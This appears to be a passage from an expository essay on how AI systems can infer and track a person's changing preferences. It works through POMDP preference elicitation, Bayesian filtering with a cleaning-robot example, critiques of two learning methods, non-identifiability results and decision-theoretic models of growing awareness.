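Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, considers a system that must make one decision for a user without knowing her utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The hidden state is u, and the belief P is a probability density over utility functions. The system knows how likely each decision is to lead to each outcome. At each step it can either decide, which ends the process, or ask a question q at a cost c(q) that reflects the user's time and effort.

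In a typical question, the user chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability l and the worst one otherwise. If she chooses the guaranteed outcome, its utility is probably at least l. This isn't certain because users make mistakes, and the model gives each kind of mistake a fixed probability.

If Pᵣ is the belief after answer r, the value of a belief is

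V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) V(Pᵣ) ] }

The first term is the expected utility of the best decision now. The second is the value of asking the best question and continuing from whatever belief the answer produces. An answer is useful only if it can lead to a different decision, so the system can ignore anything about the user that would not affect its choice.

Earlier methods valued each question on its own. Boutilier shows with an example why this can fail. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones (utility about 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05). The system does not know which pair she likes. Each pair has a decision that yields one of its two outcomes with equal probability. A seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

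At the start, each risky decision has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe decision, at 0.75, is best. Suppose one question reveals that she likes outcome 2. Two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, which is less than the safe decision's 0.75. No single answer can change the decision, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. But two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. If each question reduces utility by 0.02, the system loses at most 0.06 to gain 0.20, leaving aside the occasional wrong answer.

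Such problems are hard to solve. Boutilier approximated the value function with quadratic functions, which took about three hours of computation for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. After that, choosing the next question took hundredths of a second. The system usually asked few questions, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones because the approximation was loose.

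In this model the utility function never changes, and Boutilier leaves changing utilities to later work. If u can change, the prediction step is no longer trivial, because the belief spreads out again between observations and earlier answers gradually become less reliable. If the owner says she wants speed and the robot then gets no new information for a week, its confidence should depend on how stable her preference is. If her preference persists from one day to the next with probability 0.9, the robot should be only 60% sure at the end of the week that she wants speed. With a probability of 0.99, it should be 93% sure.

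### Two complaints

The robot can track what its owner wants with the same two steps. Suppose it cleans in fast mode and is 95% sure that she wants speed. Each day, she complains with probability 0.2 if she wants speed (perhaps because she has a headache) and with probability 0.8 if she wants quiet. She then complains two days in a row.

With a persistence p of 0.9, the robot first allows for a change overnight. Its belief in speed falls to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 before it has heard anything. After the first complaint, Bayes' rule gives

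0.86 × 0.2 / (0.86 × 0.2 + 0.14 × 0.8) = 0.61

The second day works in the same way. The table gives the robot's belief that she wants speed, for three values of p.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| After the first night | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| After the first complaint | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| After the second night | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
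| After the second complaint | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

All three robots received the same complaints and interpret them in the same way. The first now estimates that she probably wants quiet, the second is undecided, and the third still leans towards speed. They differ only in how often they assume people's preferences change, so the assumed drift rate governs how fast an agent revises its estimate of a person's preference.

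The difference grows after a long silence. A robot that rules out drift multiplies its odds on speed by four each day without a complaint. If it starts from even odds and hears nothing for thirty days, it needs thirty complaints in a row to return to even odds. With p = 0.9, a robot that allows for drift never raises its belief in speed above 0.965, and two complaints in a row always bring it below one half. With p = 0.99, the limit is 0.997 and it takes three complaints.

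It isn't always better to assume faster drift, though. Even an owner who always wants speed will eventually complain twice in a row, after 30 days on average, and the robot with p = 0.9 will then misjudge her preference.

The value of asking a question also depends on the drift rate. Suppose that on the third morning the robot has to choose a mode and keep it for good, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 2 for changing. With p = 0.9, it now assigns probability 0.69 to her wanting quiet. The right mode is worth 3.57 more than the wrong one, as calculated earlier, so the expected gain from changing without asking is (0.69 − 0.31) × 3.57 − 2, or about −0.6, and the robot should not do it. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it changes only when she says "quiet", which gives an expected gain of 0.69 × 1.57, or about 1.1. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than that.

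With p = 0.99, the robot is almost evenly split between the two modes, but the right mode is worth 8.47 more than the wrong one, and the same calculation gives the question a value of 3.3. The answer is worth three times as much because it will stay true for longer. A robot therefore most needs to ask people whose wishes change quickly, even though their answers are the least useful.

### Dynamic Preference Inference

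Someone has to supply the filter with the possible preferences, the drift rate and the probability of a complaint. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) try to learn a similar process from experience. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), is for agents that have several objectives and receive a separate reward for each one at every step. The preference weights ω, which add up to 1, express how much each objective counts, and DPI treats them as hidden and changing.

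A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one input to the next, takes the last few states as input (three in the main experiments). For each objective, it outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. Drawing a value from each curve and rescaling the values so that they are positive and add up to 1 gives one possible set of weights. Together, the curves are the agent's approximate posterior, its belief about ω given the recent history.

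To train this encoder, the method needs a measure of how well a set of weights fits the recent history e. DPI uses the evidence model

p(e | ω) ∝ exp(β ω·G)

where G is a list of returns, one per objective, which the agent estimates from that history. The product ω·G is the total return under the weights ω, and β, which Cao and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly it counts. Training pushes the encoder towards weights with a high ω·G, while a penalty keeps it close to a prior that treats all objectives alike.

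To act, the agent draws eight sets of weights from its posterior and keeps the set with the highest predicted weighted return. A preference-conditioned policy takes these weights as input and chooses the action. Two further training terms align the predicted weights with the direction of the returns and match them to the set the agent chose.

Cao and colleagues tested DPI mainly in two simulated environments. In Queue, an agent waits for food and can cut in line, which is unfair and uses energy. The queue may suddenly grow, the service may slow down, or the agent may lose energy. In Maze, the agent has to reach a goal within 200 steps, and sudden events shorten its deadline, add hazards or double the energy that each step uses. They trained every method with 10 random seeds and evaluated each seed on 200 episodes. These are the success rates:

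| Method | Queue | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fixed weights | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Weights redrawn at random | 11.4% | 0.01% |
| Hand-written weights for each type of event | 10.1% | 0% |
| Envelope Q-learning with rule-based weights | 25.1% | 0.01% |
| DPI | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| PPO rewarded only for success | 46.9% | 61.1% |
| Oracle that is told about events | 49.3% | 62.9% |

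DPI does far better than the methods in the first five rows, but three of those do worse than random actions in Queue, so they are not very strong baselines. PPO, in the second-to-last row, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that DPI also uses to train its policy. Given a single unchanging reward for success, PPO succeeded slightly more often than DPI in both environments. Cao and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that DPI has the higher success rate in this comparison too.

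The average return over all objectives is a better argument for DPI. DPI scored 10.3 in Queue and 30.2 in Maze, while PPO trained on success scored −5.6 and −15.3. PPO trained on return scored higher than DPI, at 15.0 and 85.6, but almost never completed the task. Only DPI did reasonably well on both return and success. In a third experiment, with a simulated running robot, DPI succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with 53% for the envelope method and nearly 100% for the oracle.

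### Whose preference does it infer?

These experiments do not include a user. The events change the agent's circumstances, but its preferences could stay the same throughout, since it could always prefer to get the food or reach the goal with as little damage as possible. PPO succeeds with one fixed reward, which fits this reading. The experiments also have no true ω to compare with the inferred one, so they can test whether shifting the weights helps the agent but not whether the weights are correct.

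A more basic doubt about the evidence model is that it may treat the robot's own behavior as evidence of what its owner wants. Suppose the cleaning robot used the model with two objectives, speed and quiet, and had recently earned a return of 3 for speed and 0 for quiet. The weights (0.9, 0.1) give a total of 2.7 and the weights (0.1, 0.9) give 0.3, so the model rates the first set about 11 times (e²·⁴) as likely as the second. But the robot earned its return for speed because it was cleaning in fast mode, and it would infer that the owner likes speed even if she had wanted quiet all along.

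The two-complaint filter avoids this mistake because the probabilities of a complaint and of no complaint add up to 1 for each preference. A complaint therefore favours quiet only because it is more likely under quiet than under speed. DPI assumes that the corresponding normalising term does not depend on the weights, so a history supports whichever weights give it a high score, even if almost any other history would have scored just as well under them.

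Choosing among eight samples has the same effect, since the agent keeps the weights with the highest expected return. The term that aligns the weights with the returns does too, and Cao and colleagues say it discourages the agent from caring about objectives it cannot currently attain. They cite the match between the inferred weights and the rewards, especially after an event, as evidence of interpretability, but this match is not very surprising because they trained the weights to align with the returns.

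DPI thus seems to select goals that are going well rather than infer anyone's wishes. Cao and colleagues mostly describe an agent that works out its own priorities, though, and they cite psychological research on how people give up unattainable goals. Their opening example is a hungry person in a queue who starts out patient and ends up rationalising a decision to cut in. DPI is quite plausible as a model of that person. But the same behaviour would be a defect in a household robot, because the robot could satisfy its inferred preferences by ceasing to care about whatever it does badly. To learn its owner's wishes, the robot would need evidence that depends on them, such as her complaints.

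### Tracking preferences and budgets together

BECON, the method of Bui and Huynh, does use such evidence. At every step, its agent receives a stated preference and budget, either of which may be noisy, late or incomplete. The hidden task consists of the true weights ω and a budget B, the highest expected cost acceptable at that step, and both drift. For example, a user might come to care more about comfort than speed while also tolerating less risk.

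A recurrent network reads the recent history and produces a belief, from which BECON computes its own estimates of ω and B. It then mixes these with the stated values:

fused preference = (1 − α) · stated + α · inferred

The weight α is smaller when the belief is more uncertain, and differs between objectives. The agent uses the fused values to choose actions, and the fused budget also determines how heavily it penalises excessive costs.

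Bui and Huynh derive how much history such an agent should use. If it looks back L steps and preferences drift at a rate ρ, the bound on its expected error has the form

A/√L + (L + 1)ρ/√2

where A reflects how informative the history is. A longer history averages out more noise, which shrinks the first term, but it includes more outdated preferences, which increases the second. The best L is proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3), so if preferences drift eight times as fast, the agent should look back only a quarter as far. This is the same trade-off as in the filter, where a high drift rate also makes old evidence count for less.

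The tests of BECON covered eight control tasks with drift: seven with simulated walking or running robots and one with the climate control of an office building. The agent saw preferences with added noise and budgets delayed by 20 steps. On every task, BECON earned the highest return under the true current preference, averaged over five runs. Its margin over the best competitor ranged from very small (7.08 against 7.03 for the office building) to large (4.45 against 3.37 for a humanoid robot).

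The results are weaker evidence about budget tracking. BECON never exceeded a budget, but in most cases the competitors didn't either, and none did so in more than 0.24% of steps. BECON's average costs under drift were at most 0.00205, while the budgets ranged from 0.005 to 0.020, so an agent could have stayed within them without tracking them. In a harder, separate test with tight, fixed budgets, the strongest competitor broke the limit every time on two of three tasks, while BECON almost never did.

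BECON also has less evidence to work with than Bui and Huynh describe. In their model, past statements are the only part of the history that carries information about ω. The reward for each objective and the cost depend only on the situation and the agent's action, so patterns in recent rewards and costs do not give indirect evidence about the hidden task, as Bui and Huynh write that they do. BECON therefore works mainly by averaging noisy reports over time, which is useful but different from discovering a preference that the user has not expressed.

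Relying too much on the inferred values can sharply reduce the return. On one running task with five objectives, the return was 5.3 when the agent used only the stated preference and 6.9 when α could go up to 0.25, but it fell to 1.7 when α could go up to 1. Bui and Huynh assume that the history contains enough information to identify the preference, and they acknowledge that this may be false.

### What behaviour cannot settle

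This assumption is often false for people. The robot receives the same request for quiet whether its owner's preference has changed, their belief about dust has changed, they have started a job with calls from home, or they have pressed the wrong button.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

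The proof is short because, for any rewards, one can define a planner that produces π. An owner who chooses fast mode every day may want speed and choose well, may hate speed and always choose the worst option by her own standards, or may want nothing in particular and press the button out of habit. All three descriptions predict her behaviour perfectly. Watching her in more situations would not help tell them apart, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

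Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot resolve this ambiguity in the usual scientific way, by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Given a program for the person's policy, a few extra lines are enough to produce each of the three descriptions above. Reversing the signs of both a sensible reward function and its planner also takes very little extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

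A sensible description, by contrast, must include a lot of detail about human error. For example, it would have to state why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible description is probably more complex than the absurd ones. This conclusion is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, whereas the results about absurd and reversed descriptions are theorems that hold for any reasonable programming language.

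Nobody seriously believes that the owner hates speed and chooses it by mistake every day. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, but would argue that people rule this out using shared assumptions about what others are like, not observations.

In their poker example, Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet, and there are two plausible explanations. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Her preferences in the two cases are opposite, but her beliefs also differ, so she takes the same action.

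Drift adds another ambiguity, because either a person's preferences or the way they act on them can change. Suppose an advertising system gets a person to buy things they never bought before. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, one can say the person is still rational and has new preferences, or that they have the same preferences and no longer act on them. Both accounts fit the behaviour before and after. A system that assumes rationality will always infer that the person has come to like the products.

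The two-complaint filter has the same weakness. With a long enough record, the robot could estimate its probabilities instead of assuming them. It would find periods when the owner complains one day in five and periods when she complains four days in five, and it could estimate how long each kind lasts. But it could not tell from the record that the second kind is when she wants quiet. A robot that swapped the labels would predict her complaints equally well but clean in the wrong mode every day.

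### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Economists and engineers routinely infer preferences from behaviour, which seems feasible if one assumes enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two main approaches, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Both assume that people maximise expected rewards, given their beliefs. A theorem about arbitrary planners is no reason to doubt ordinary inferences about people, such as that most drivers prefer to arrive sooner. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers care about in a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

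Assuming rationality still leaves some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the standard result that even if an observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential". This is a bonus that the person gains on reaching a state and loses on leaving it, so it never affects what they do. Researchers have to fix the potential by convention.

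People in the same observed situation do not always choose alike. Rawat and Rust explain that many econometric models attribute this to preference shocks, which the person knows about and the researcher does not. In the standard version, today's shock does not help predict tomorrow's, and the reward function stays fixed. If a person asks for quiet twice in a row, the model therefore attributes the requests to two unrelated shocks. It cannot represent a lasting change of taste unless the researcher adds a hidden variable for it.

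*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits relevant states, the reward it learns can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For example, if a bridge closes and the model does not include closures, a commuter who takes a detour will seem to have developed a dislike of the old route, and a system that looks for drift would wrongly report a change in preference. Recording more about the person's circumstances helps, but it doesn't reveal what they believe. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world.

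The robot could instead ask, "Has something changed, or is it just the phone calls?" It would often learn more from the answer than from another month of complaints. But it has to assume that the answer is informative, and Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for caution. People's reports of their own values can shift with the order of the questions, and people are partly blind to their own biases. A noisy answer can still be worth the burden of asking, as in Boutilier's model, provided the robot has a reasonable idea of how often people answer wrongly.

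The robot can also experiment. If it shows the owner that quiet mode leaves no more dust than fast mode and she immediately changes her request, she probably held a false belief about the dust. If she switches back whenever her calls are over, her circumstances are more likely the cause. These tests are not conclusive, since news can change what people fundamentally want, as the bereavement letter did, but they help distinguish explanations that are hard to tell apart from ordinary behaviour alone.

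*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more systematic solution. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks whose reward they know or can label, then train a model to infer the reward directly from the behaviour. The model can learn typical human errors from these examples, without anyone describing them in advance. This works for a drifting preference only if the link between wants and actions stays the same while the wants change. If the owner starts a medication that makes her more sensitive to noise and more forgetful about pressing buttons, examples from before she started it would be a poor guide to what she wants now.

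## Preferences that nobody listed in advance

The methods for inferring a hidden preference all start from a list of possible preferences. The robot that counted complaints listed only two, speed and quiet, so evidence could only move probability from one to the other. Suppose her guest's question about the camera footage leads the owner to care mainly about what the robot records, and she starts switching it off whenever it enters the room. The robot counts each interruption as a complaint about noise. With the earlier numbers (a persistence of 0.9 and a starting belief of 95% in speed), after five such days in a row it assigns a 96% probability to her wanting quiet, and nothing in its calculations reveals the mistake.

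### Why updating cannot find a missing preference

Bayes' rule multiplies each preference's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that preference, so a preference that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. A preference missing from the list can't be updated at all, because the model doesn't define how likely any evidence would be under it. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 can also give nearly all the probability to the least bad listed preference, even when every one explains the evidence badly, so more data may only make the robot surer of a wrong answer.

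*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes a general feature of Bayesian learning. New information rules possibilities out, so the set of possibilities a learner considers can only shrink, although people often find that theirs grows.

A modeller could add a catch-all state, "some other preference", with a probability of perhaps 2%. Updating this probability requires an estimate of how people behave when they have an unlisted preference. Suppose the owner throws a towel over the robot. The modeller might guess that the probability of this on a given day is 0.001 if the owner prefers speed, 0.001 if the owner prefers quiet and 0.05 under the catch-all. One thrown towel then raises the probability of the catch-all from 2% to about 51%. These likelihoods are guesses, but the robot can at least treat the increase as an alarm and ask the owner what is wrong.

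The robot can't use the catch-all to choose how to clean, because the catch-all has no reward function. The Bellman equation requires a reward value for a day of fast cleaning under each preference. A modeller who enters 0 for every action assumes that the owner doesn't care what the robot does, which isn't the natural way to interpret the towel.

### What a choice of menus reveals

Economists have also studied the problem by asking what someone would give up to keep her options open. In their terms, a menu is a set of options from which she will choose later. If she knows what she will want, a menu is worth exactly as much to her as its best item.

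Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who find a menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. He proves that, under mild conditions, such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu x then has the form

V(x) = Σₛ max_b∈x U(b, s)

where each s is a taste she might have later and U(b, s) is the worth of option b under that taste, already multiplied by the taste's probability.

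For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Option a is worth 10 to her under the first taste and 0 under the second, while option b is worth 0 under the first and 8 under the second. The menu {a} is then worth 5 and the menu {b} is worth 4. With {a, b} she can take a under the first taste and b under the second, so this menu is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9. She should be willing to pay up to 4 to avoid committing to option a today.

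Now add an option c that is worth 6 under either taste. If she has to commit, c is the best choice, but if she can wait, {a, b, c} is still worth only 9, because an option adds value to a menu only if it would be the best one under some taste. A planner with an incomplete list of tastes can therefore undervalue an option. If it gives no probability to a concern about recording, it will assign no value to a setting that covers the camera, and would give up that setting for any small saving.

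The person's choices between menus do not separate how likely a taste is from how much is at stake under it, though the formula may suggest that they do. If a were worth 50 with probability 0.1 and b were worth 4.44 with probability 0.9, the three menus would still be worth 5, 4 and 9.

A diner's choices between menus may not reveal which tastes she has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a diner who always prefers a longer menu. Two different sets of three tastes explain her choices. The table lists the value of each dish under each taste.

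| Dish | Tastes with ties | Tastes without ties |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| b₂ | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| b₃ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with ties, and 3, 5 and 6 without them. Longer menus are worth more in both cases, but the two sets have no taste in common.

Dekel and colleagues solve this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the diner can have b₁ or a coin toss between b₂ and b₃, and the restaurant offers to add a coin toss between b₁ and b₂. If her tastes involve ties, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. If they don't, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because the new coin toss is the best item under one of the three tastes. So her response to the offer shows which explanation is right.

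Their general result is that the set of tastes is essentially unique if each future taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. Besides some standard conditions, the theorem only requires that the diner not care whether she may also choose at random among the items on her menu. The size of the set then measures how uncertain she is about what she will want. Unlike Kreps's original theorem, this one also covers people who would rather keep a tempting dish off the menu. It still doesn't directly identify the probabilities of the different tastes.

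### Taste shocks that follow a Markov process

Kreps's diner chooses a menu once. A saver has to do something similar every month, because the money she keeps is a menu for later. Krishna and Sadowski (2012), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, extend the theory to such problems. In their basic model, the saver draws a new taste each period, independently of the last one. One can write the value of a menu as

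V(x) = Σₛ μ(s) · max_(c,y)∈x [ U(c, s) + δV(y) ]

where μ(s) is the probability of taste s, c is what she consumes now, y is the menu she leaves for the next period, and δ is the discount factor. This is a Bellman equation in which she learns her taste just before she acts.

In the more general model, the probability of each taste depends on an observable state of the world that follows a Markov process. For example, someone who is ill may want comfort on most days, but not all. Her taste doesn't carry over from one day to the next, but her illness does, which keeps the same tastes likely.

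Krishna and Sadowski prove that behaviour uniquely identifies both the process that governs tastes and the discount factor. They can identify more than Dekel and colleagues could from menus, probably because saving provides a common unit. The amount of tomorrow's money a person would give up for a meal today measures how strongly they want the meal under today's taste. The result doesn't contradict the theorems on the limits of inferring preferences from behaviour, because it assumes a particular kind of rationality and uses choices between whole menus.

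These models rigorously treat a changing taste much like a state variable. But the state that drives the tastes is exogenous, so the saver's choices cannot change what she will want. She also knows every taste she might have from the start.

### Can unforeseen tastes count as states?

Kreps later reinterpreted his theorem as a model of unforeseen contingencies. A good argument for this reading is that a planner only needs to know how the owner will rank the available actions, not why. If the robot has three settings (fast, quiet and off), there are only six ways to rank them, leaving aside ties. Her worry about the camera must lead to one of these six rankings, as must anything else a guest might bring up. The list of possible preferences is therefore complete even though nobody has thought of cameras.

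Dekel and colleagues describe this as replacing unforeseen external possibilities with foreseen payoff possibilities. They also mention Maskin and Tirole's related argument that, in contracts, it doesn't matter if people cannot describe the physical possibilities, as long as everyone knows the possible payoffs. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the person in their model foresees her future tastes or only behaves as if she did.

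The list of rankings grows quickly, with over 3.6 million for ten settings. Planning also requires knowing how likely each ranking is and how strongly the owner prefers one setting to another. A more basic problem is that the list is complete only while the settings stay the same.

Piermont's objection in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (2017) is based on options that the decision maker has not yet heard of. In his example, Hal will buy a phone in six months and has to tell his mother today which one to get. If he is uncertain only about the phones he knows, he can leave instructions that cover every case, such as "buy x if it is cheaper than y, and otherwise buy y". But Hal has never heard of a third phone, z, and he knows that there may be phones he has never heard of. He cannot write an instruction about z, so he may prefer to wait, even if waiting has a drawback.

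Piermont proves that in a model with finitely many states, a fully aware person can always find a contingent plan that is as good as waiting. If someone finds no contingent plan as good as waiting, she must know that she may be unaware of something. Ordinary uncertainty cannot produce this behaviour. An experimenter could test for it by asking Hal for his best plan and the payment he would want for committing to it. A randomly drawn payment then determines whether he has to commit, which makes it best for him to answer honestly. If Hal is fully aware, he will ask for nothing. The experimenter never has to mention z, and mentioning it would remove the unawareness that the test is meant to detect.

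Piermont also proves that full awareness can explain every preference covered by Kreps's theorem, so paying for a larger menu is not evidence of unawareness. Rejecting every plan is evidence of it, but only if the plans can depend on anything the person will later know. A fully aware person may also want to wait if the best plan depends on her mood and nobody else can verify it. As Piermont acknowledges for contracts, unawareness and unverifiable information have the same effect, so they would be hard to tell apart outside a carefully designed experiment.

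If the robot's settings are fixed, the six rankings are enough to represent the owner's new concern. The objection applies only when the concern also introduces a new action, such as cleaning with the camera covered. This probably happens often, because people who start to care about something usually look for ways to act on it.

A model with more states can assign a value to waiting, but it cannot include the instruction the planner would have written had it known more. Solving an augmented MDP produces a policy that specifies in advance what to do in every state of the model. According to its own model, then, a robot that has solved an augmented MDP gains nothing from letting anyone revise that policy later.

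Learning of a new option can also change how much someone values waiting. In an example by Piermont, an employer knows of a way of working that a job candidate has never heard of and that would make both of them better off at the planned wage. But hearing about it would make the candidate wonder what else he has missed, and he would demand more before committing. The employer stays silent, expecting to earn 3 that way and only 2.5 by speaking up.

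### Making room for a discovery

Suppose the robot asks about the towel and learns that its owner dislikes being filmed. It now has to fit this new preference into its beliefs. Karni and Vierø propose a rule for such cases, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it scales down the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

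If the robot assigned probability 0.6 to speed and 0.4 to quiet, and it now assigns 0.2 to privacy, the other two fall to 0.48 and 0.32. Speed is still 1.5 times as likely as quiet. If the robot later rules out privacy, Bayes' rule restores the original 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name.

In the formal model, a state specifies which consequence each action would have. Two actions and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states, while adding a third action instead splits each of the original four in two. This construction also includes links that people had considered impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but assigned zero probability to a connection, and Bayes' rule could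 never have raised that probability.

The rule doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, so the 0.2 for privacy has to come from somewhere else. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply its prior probabilities either. This is fair, but the robot needs the number before it has collected any evidence about privacy.

Keeping the ratios is reasonable if the discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio between speed and quiet depends only on how well those two explain the evidence, so adding a third explanation doesn't change it. But suppose quiet mode also keeps the robot out of the bedroom. Anyone who dislikes being filmed there has a reason to ask for quiet mode, so the robot should now raise the probability of a request for quiet mode relative to one for fast mode. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, discuss counterexamples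 to reverse Bayesianism and accept that growing awareness can change beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways.

Karni and Vierø's theory is also limited as an account of drift, because it assumes that a person ranks gambles over familiar outcomes in the same way before and after the discovery. The robot can use their rule to update its beliefs about its owner. But as a theory of the owner herself, it excludes the possibility that the guest's question changed how she weighs speed against quiet.

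### Expecting to be surprised

Reverse Bayesianism describes someone who is surprised each time and never expects another surprise. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence called "none of the above", with its own probability and utility. The utility represents the person's attitude to the unknown, which may be fear, excitement or indifference.

Karni and Vierø use the example of an old medicine with a long record and a newly approved one that did better in trials. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the old medicine succeeds with probability 0.70. The new one succeeds with probability 0.75, fails with probability 0.15, and has some unforeseen effect with probability 0.10. If that effect has utility u, the new medicine is worth 0.75 + 0.10u, so the patient should take it if u is above −0.5. A more fearful patient may bet that the new medicine is more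 likely to succeed and still take the old one. They point out that this would make no sense if she thought success and failure were the only possibilities.

Adding "none of the above" to a standard model as one more outcome would not be enough. The patient would have to compare options that are certain to give her an outcome she cannot describe, and with a fixed set of states, her probability of discovering something new could never change. In Karni and Vierø's model, a bet can yield an unknown consequence only in states where someone discovers one, so the bet can always be settled.

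After a discovery, the patient keeps the same probability ratios among the states she could fully describe beforehand, and among the states that involved something unforeseen. If she thought the new medicine was five times as likely as the old one to have an unforeseen effect, then after the first such effect appears, she still thinks the new medicine is five times as likely as the old one to have that effect or one still unknown.

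A discovery may make a person feel less ignorant or more ignorant, so the balance between the describable states and the rest can change. The table applies this to the robot, with illustrative numbers.

| | Speed | Quiet | Privacy | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 0.54 | 0.36 | – | 0.10 |
| After it, less left to discover | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| After it, as much left as before | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
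| After it, more left than expected | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Speed remains 1.5 times as likely as quiet in every row. The theory allows all three reactions to the discovery and doesn't favour any of them.

A sequential planner also has to consider surprises that follow earlier surprises. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2017) extends the theory to many periods. With two actions and one known consequence, there are 4 states after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. If awareness couldn't grow, a model that also started with 4 states would have 16 after two periods and 64 after three. To keep the problem manageable, Vierø assumes that the agent treats all unknown consequences alike and that her attitude to the unknown never changes. The agent then plans with her current estimate of her future utility function. After a discovery, she may change her plan but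 still think the earlier one was right given what she knew.

Vierø also mentions work by Halpern, Rong and Saxena on MDPs in which the agent doesn't know all the states and actions. Their agent has an "explore" action that may reveal actions it was unaware of, and under some conditions it can learn to act almost optimally in a reasonable time. The household robot's closest equivalent would be an open question, such as "Is there anything else about my work that bothers you?"

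### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

Someone has to assign a value to the unknown outcome, and the philosopher Laurie Paul doubts that this is always possible for transformative experiences, such as having a first child. She argues that some people care what being a parent feels like but can find out only by becoming one, which may also give them new preferences. She concludes that they cannot make this choice rationally in the usual way, because they don't know how much they would value being a parent.

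Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept much of this but reject the conclusion. They argue that the prospective parent lacks awareness of some possibilities. She may never have thought of a kind of tiredness that still lets her function, or realised that her child's sociability will affect how much she enjoys company. But she can expect such discoveries and add a column headed "??" to her table of possible events.

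To fill in that column, she should ask how she would value the outcome if she were more aware but otherwise the same. If she is unsure, she takes an average over the value functions vᵢ⁺ that she might have by then:

v(outcome) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) · vᵢ⁺(outcome)

For example, if she thinks there is a 70% chance that her more aware self would value the unknown part of parenthood at 5 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −10, she should enter 0.5. The formula assumes that her probabilities for the events will stay the same, that she is indifferent to which of these value functions she ends up with, and that nothing else about her changes in a way that makes her a worse judge. Steele and Stefánsson admit that their principle may rarely apply.

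Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she can get the probabilities from people like her who have already had the experience, and from similar decisions in her own past. The economists Grant and Quiggin had suggested a cruder lesson from experience, that unexpected things are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think the lesson should depend on the kind of decision. Someone who has changed careers before, for example, may have found that some surprises were moderately good and others moderately bad. They regard a general attitude to the unknown, as in the medicine example, as a last resort.

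The reply seems right but incomplete. A prospective parent can learn a lot from other parents, and it would be odd to call her irrational for using what she learns. But it is hard to find a parent who has learned what parenthood is like without changing in other ways. Many parents, for example, come to value their old freedom less. Steele and Stefánsson say that she should defer only to future selves who are more enlightened, but the formula doesn't determine whether caring less about freedom is enlightenment or just a different taste, so she has to decide that herself.

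### Paying for reversibility and delay

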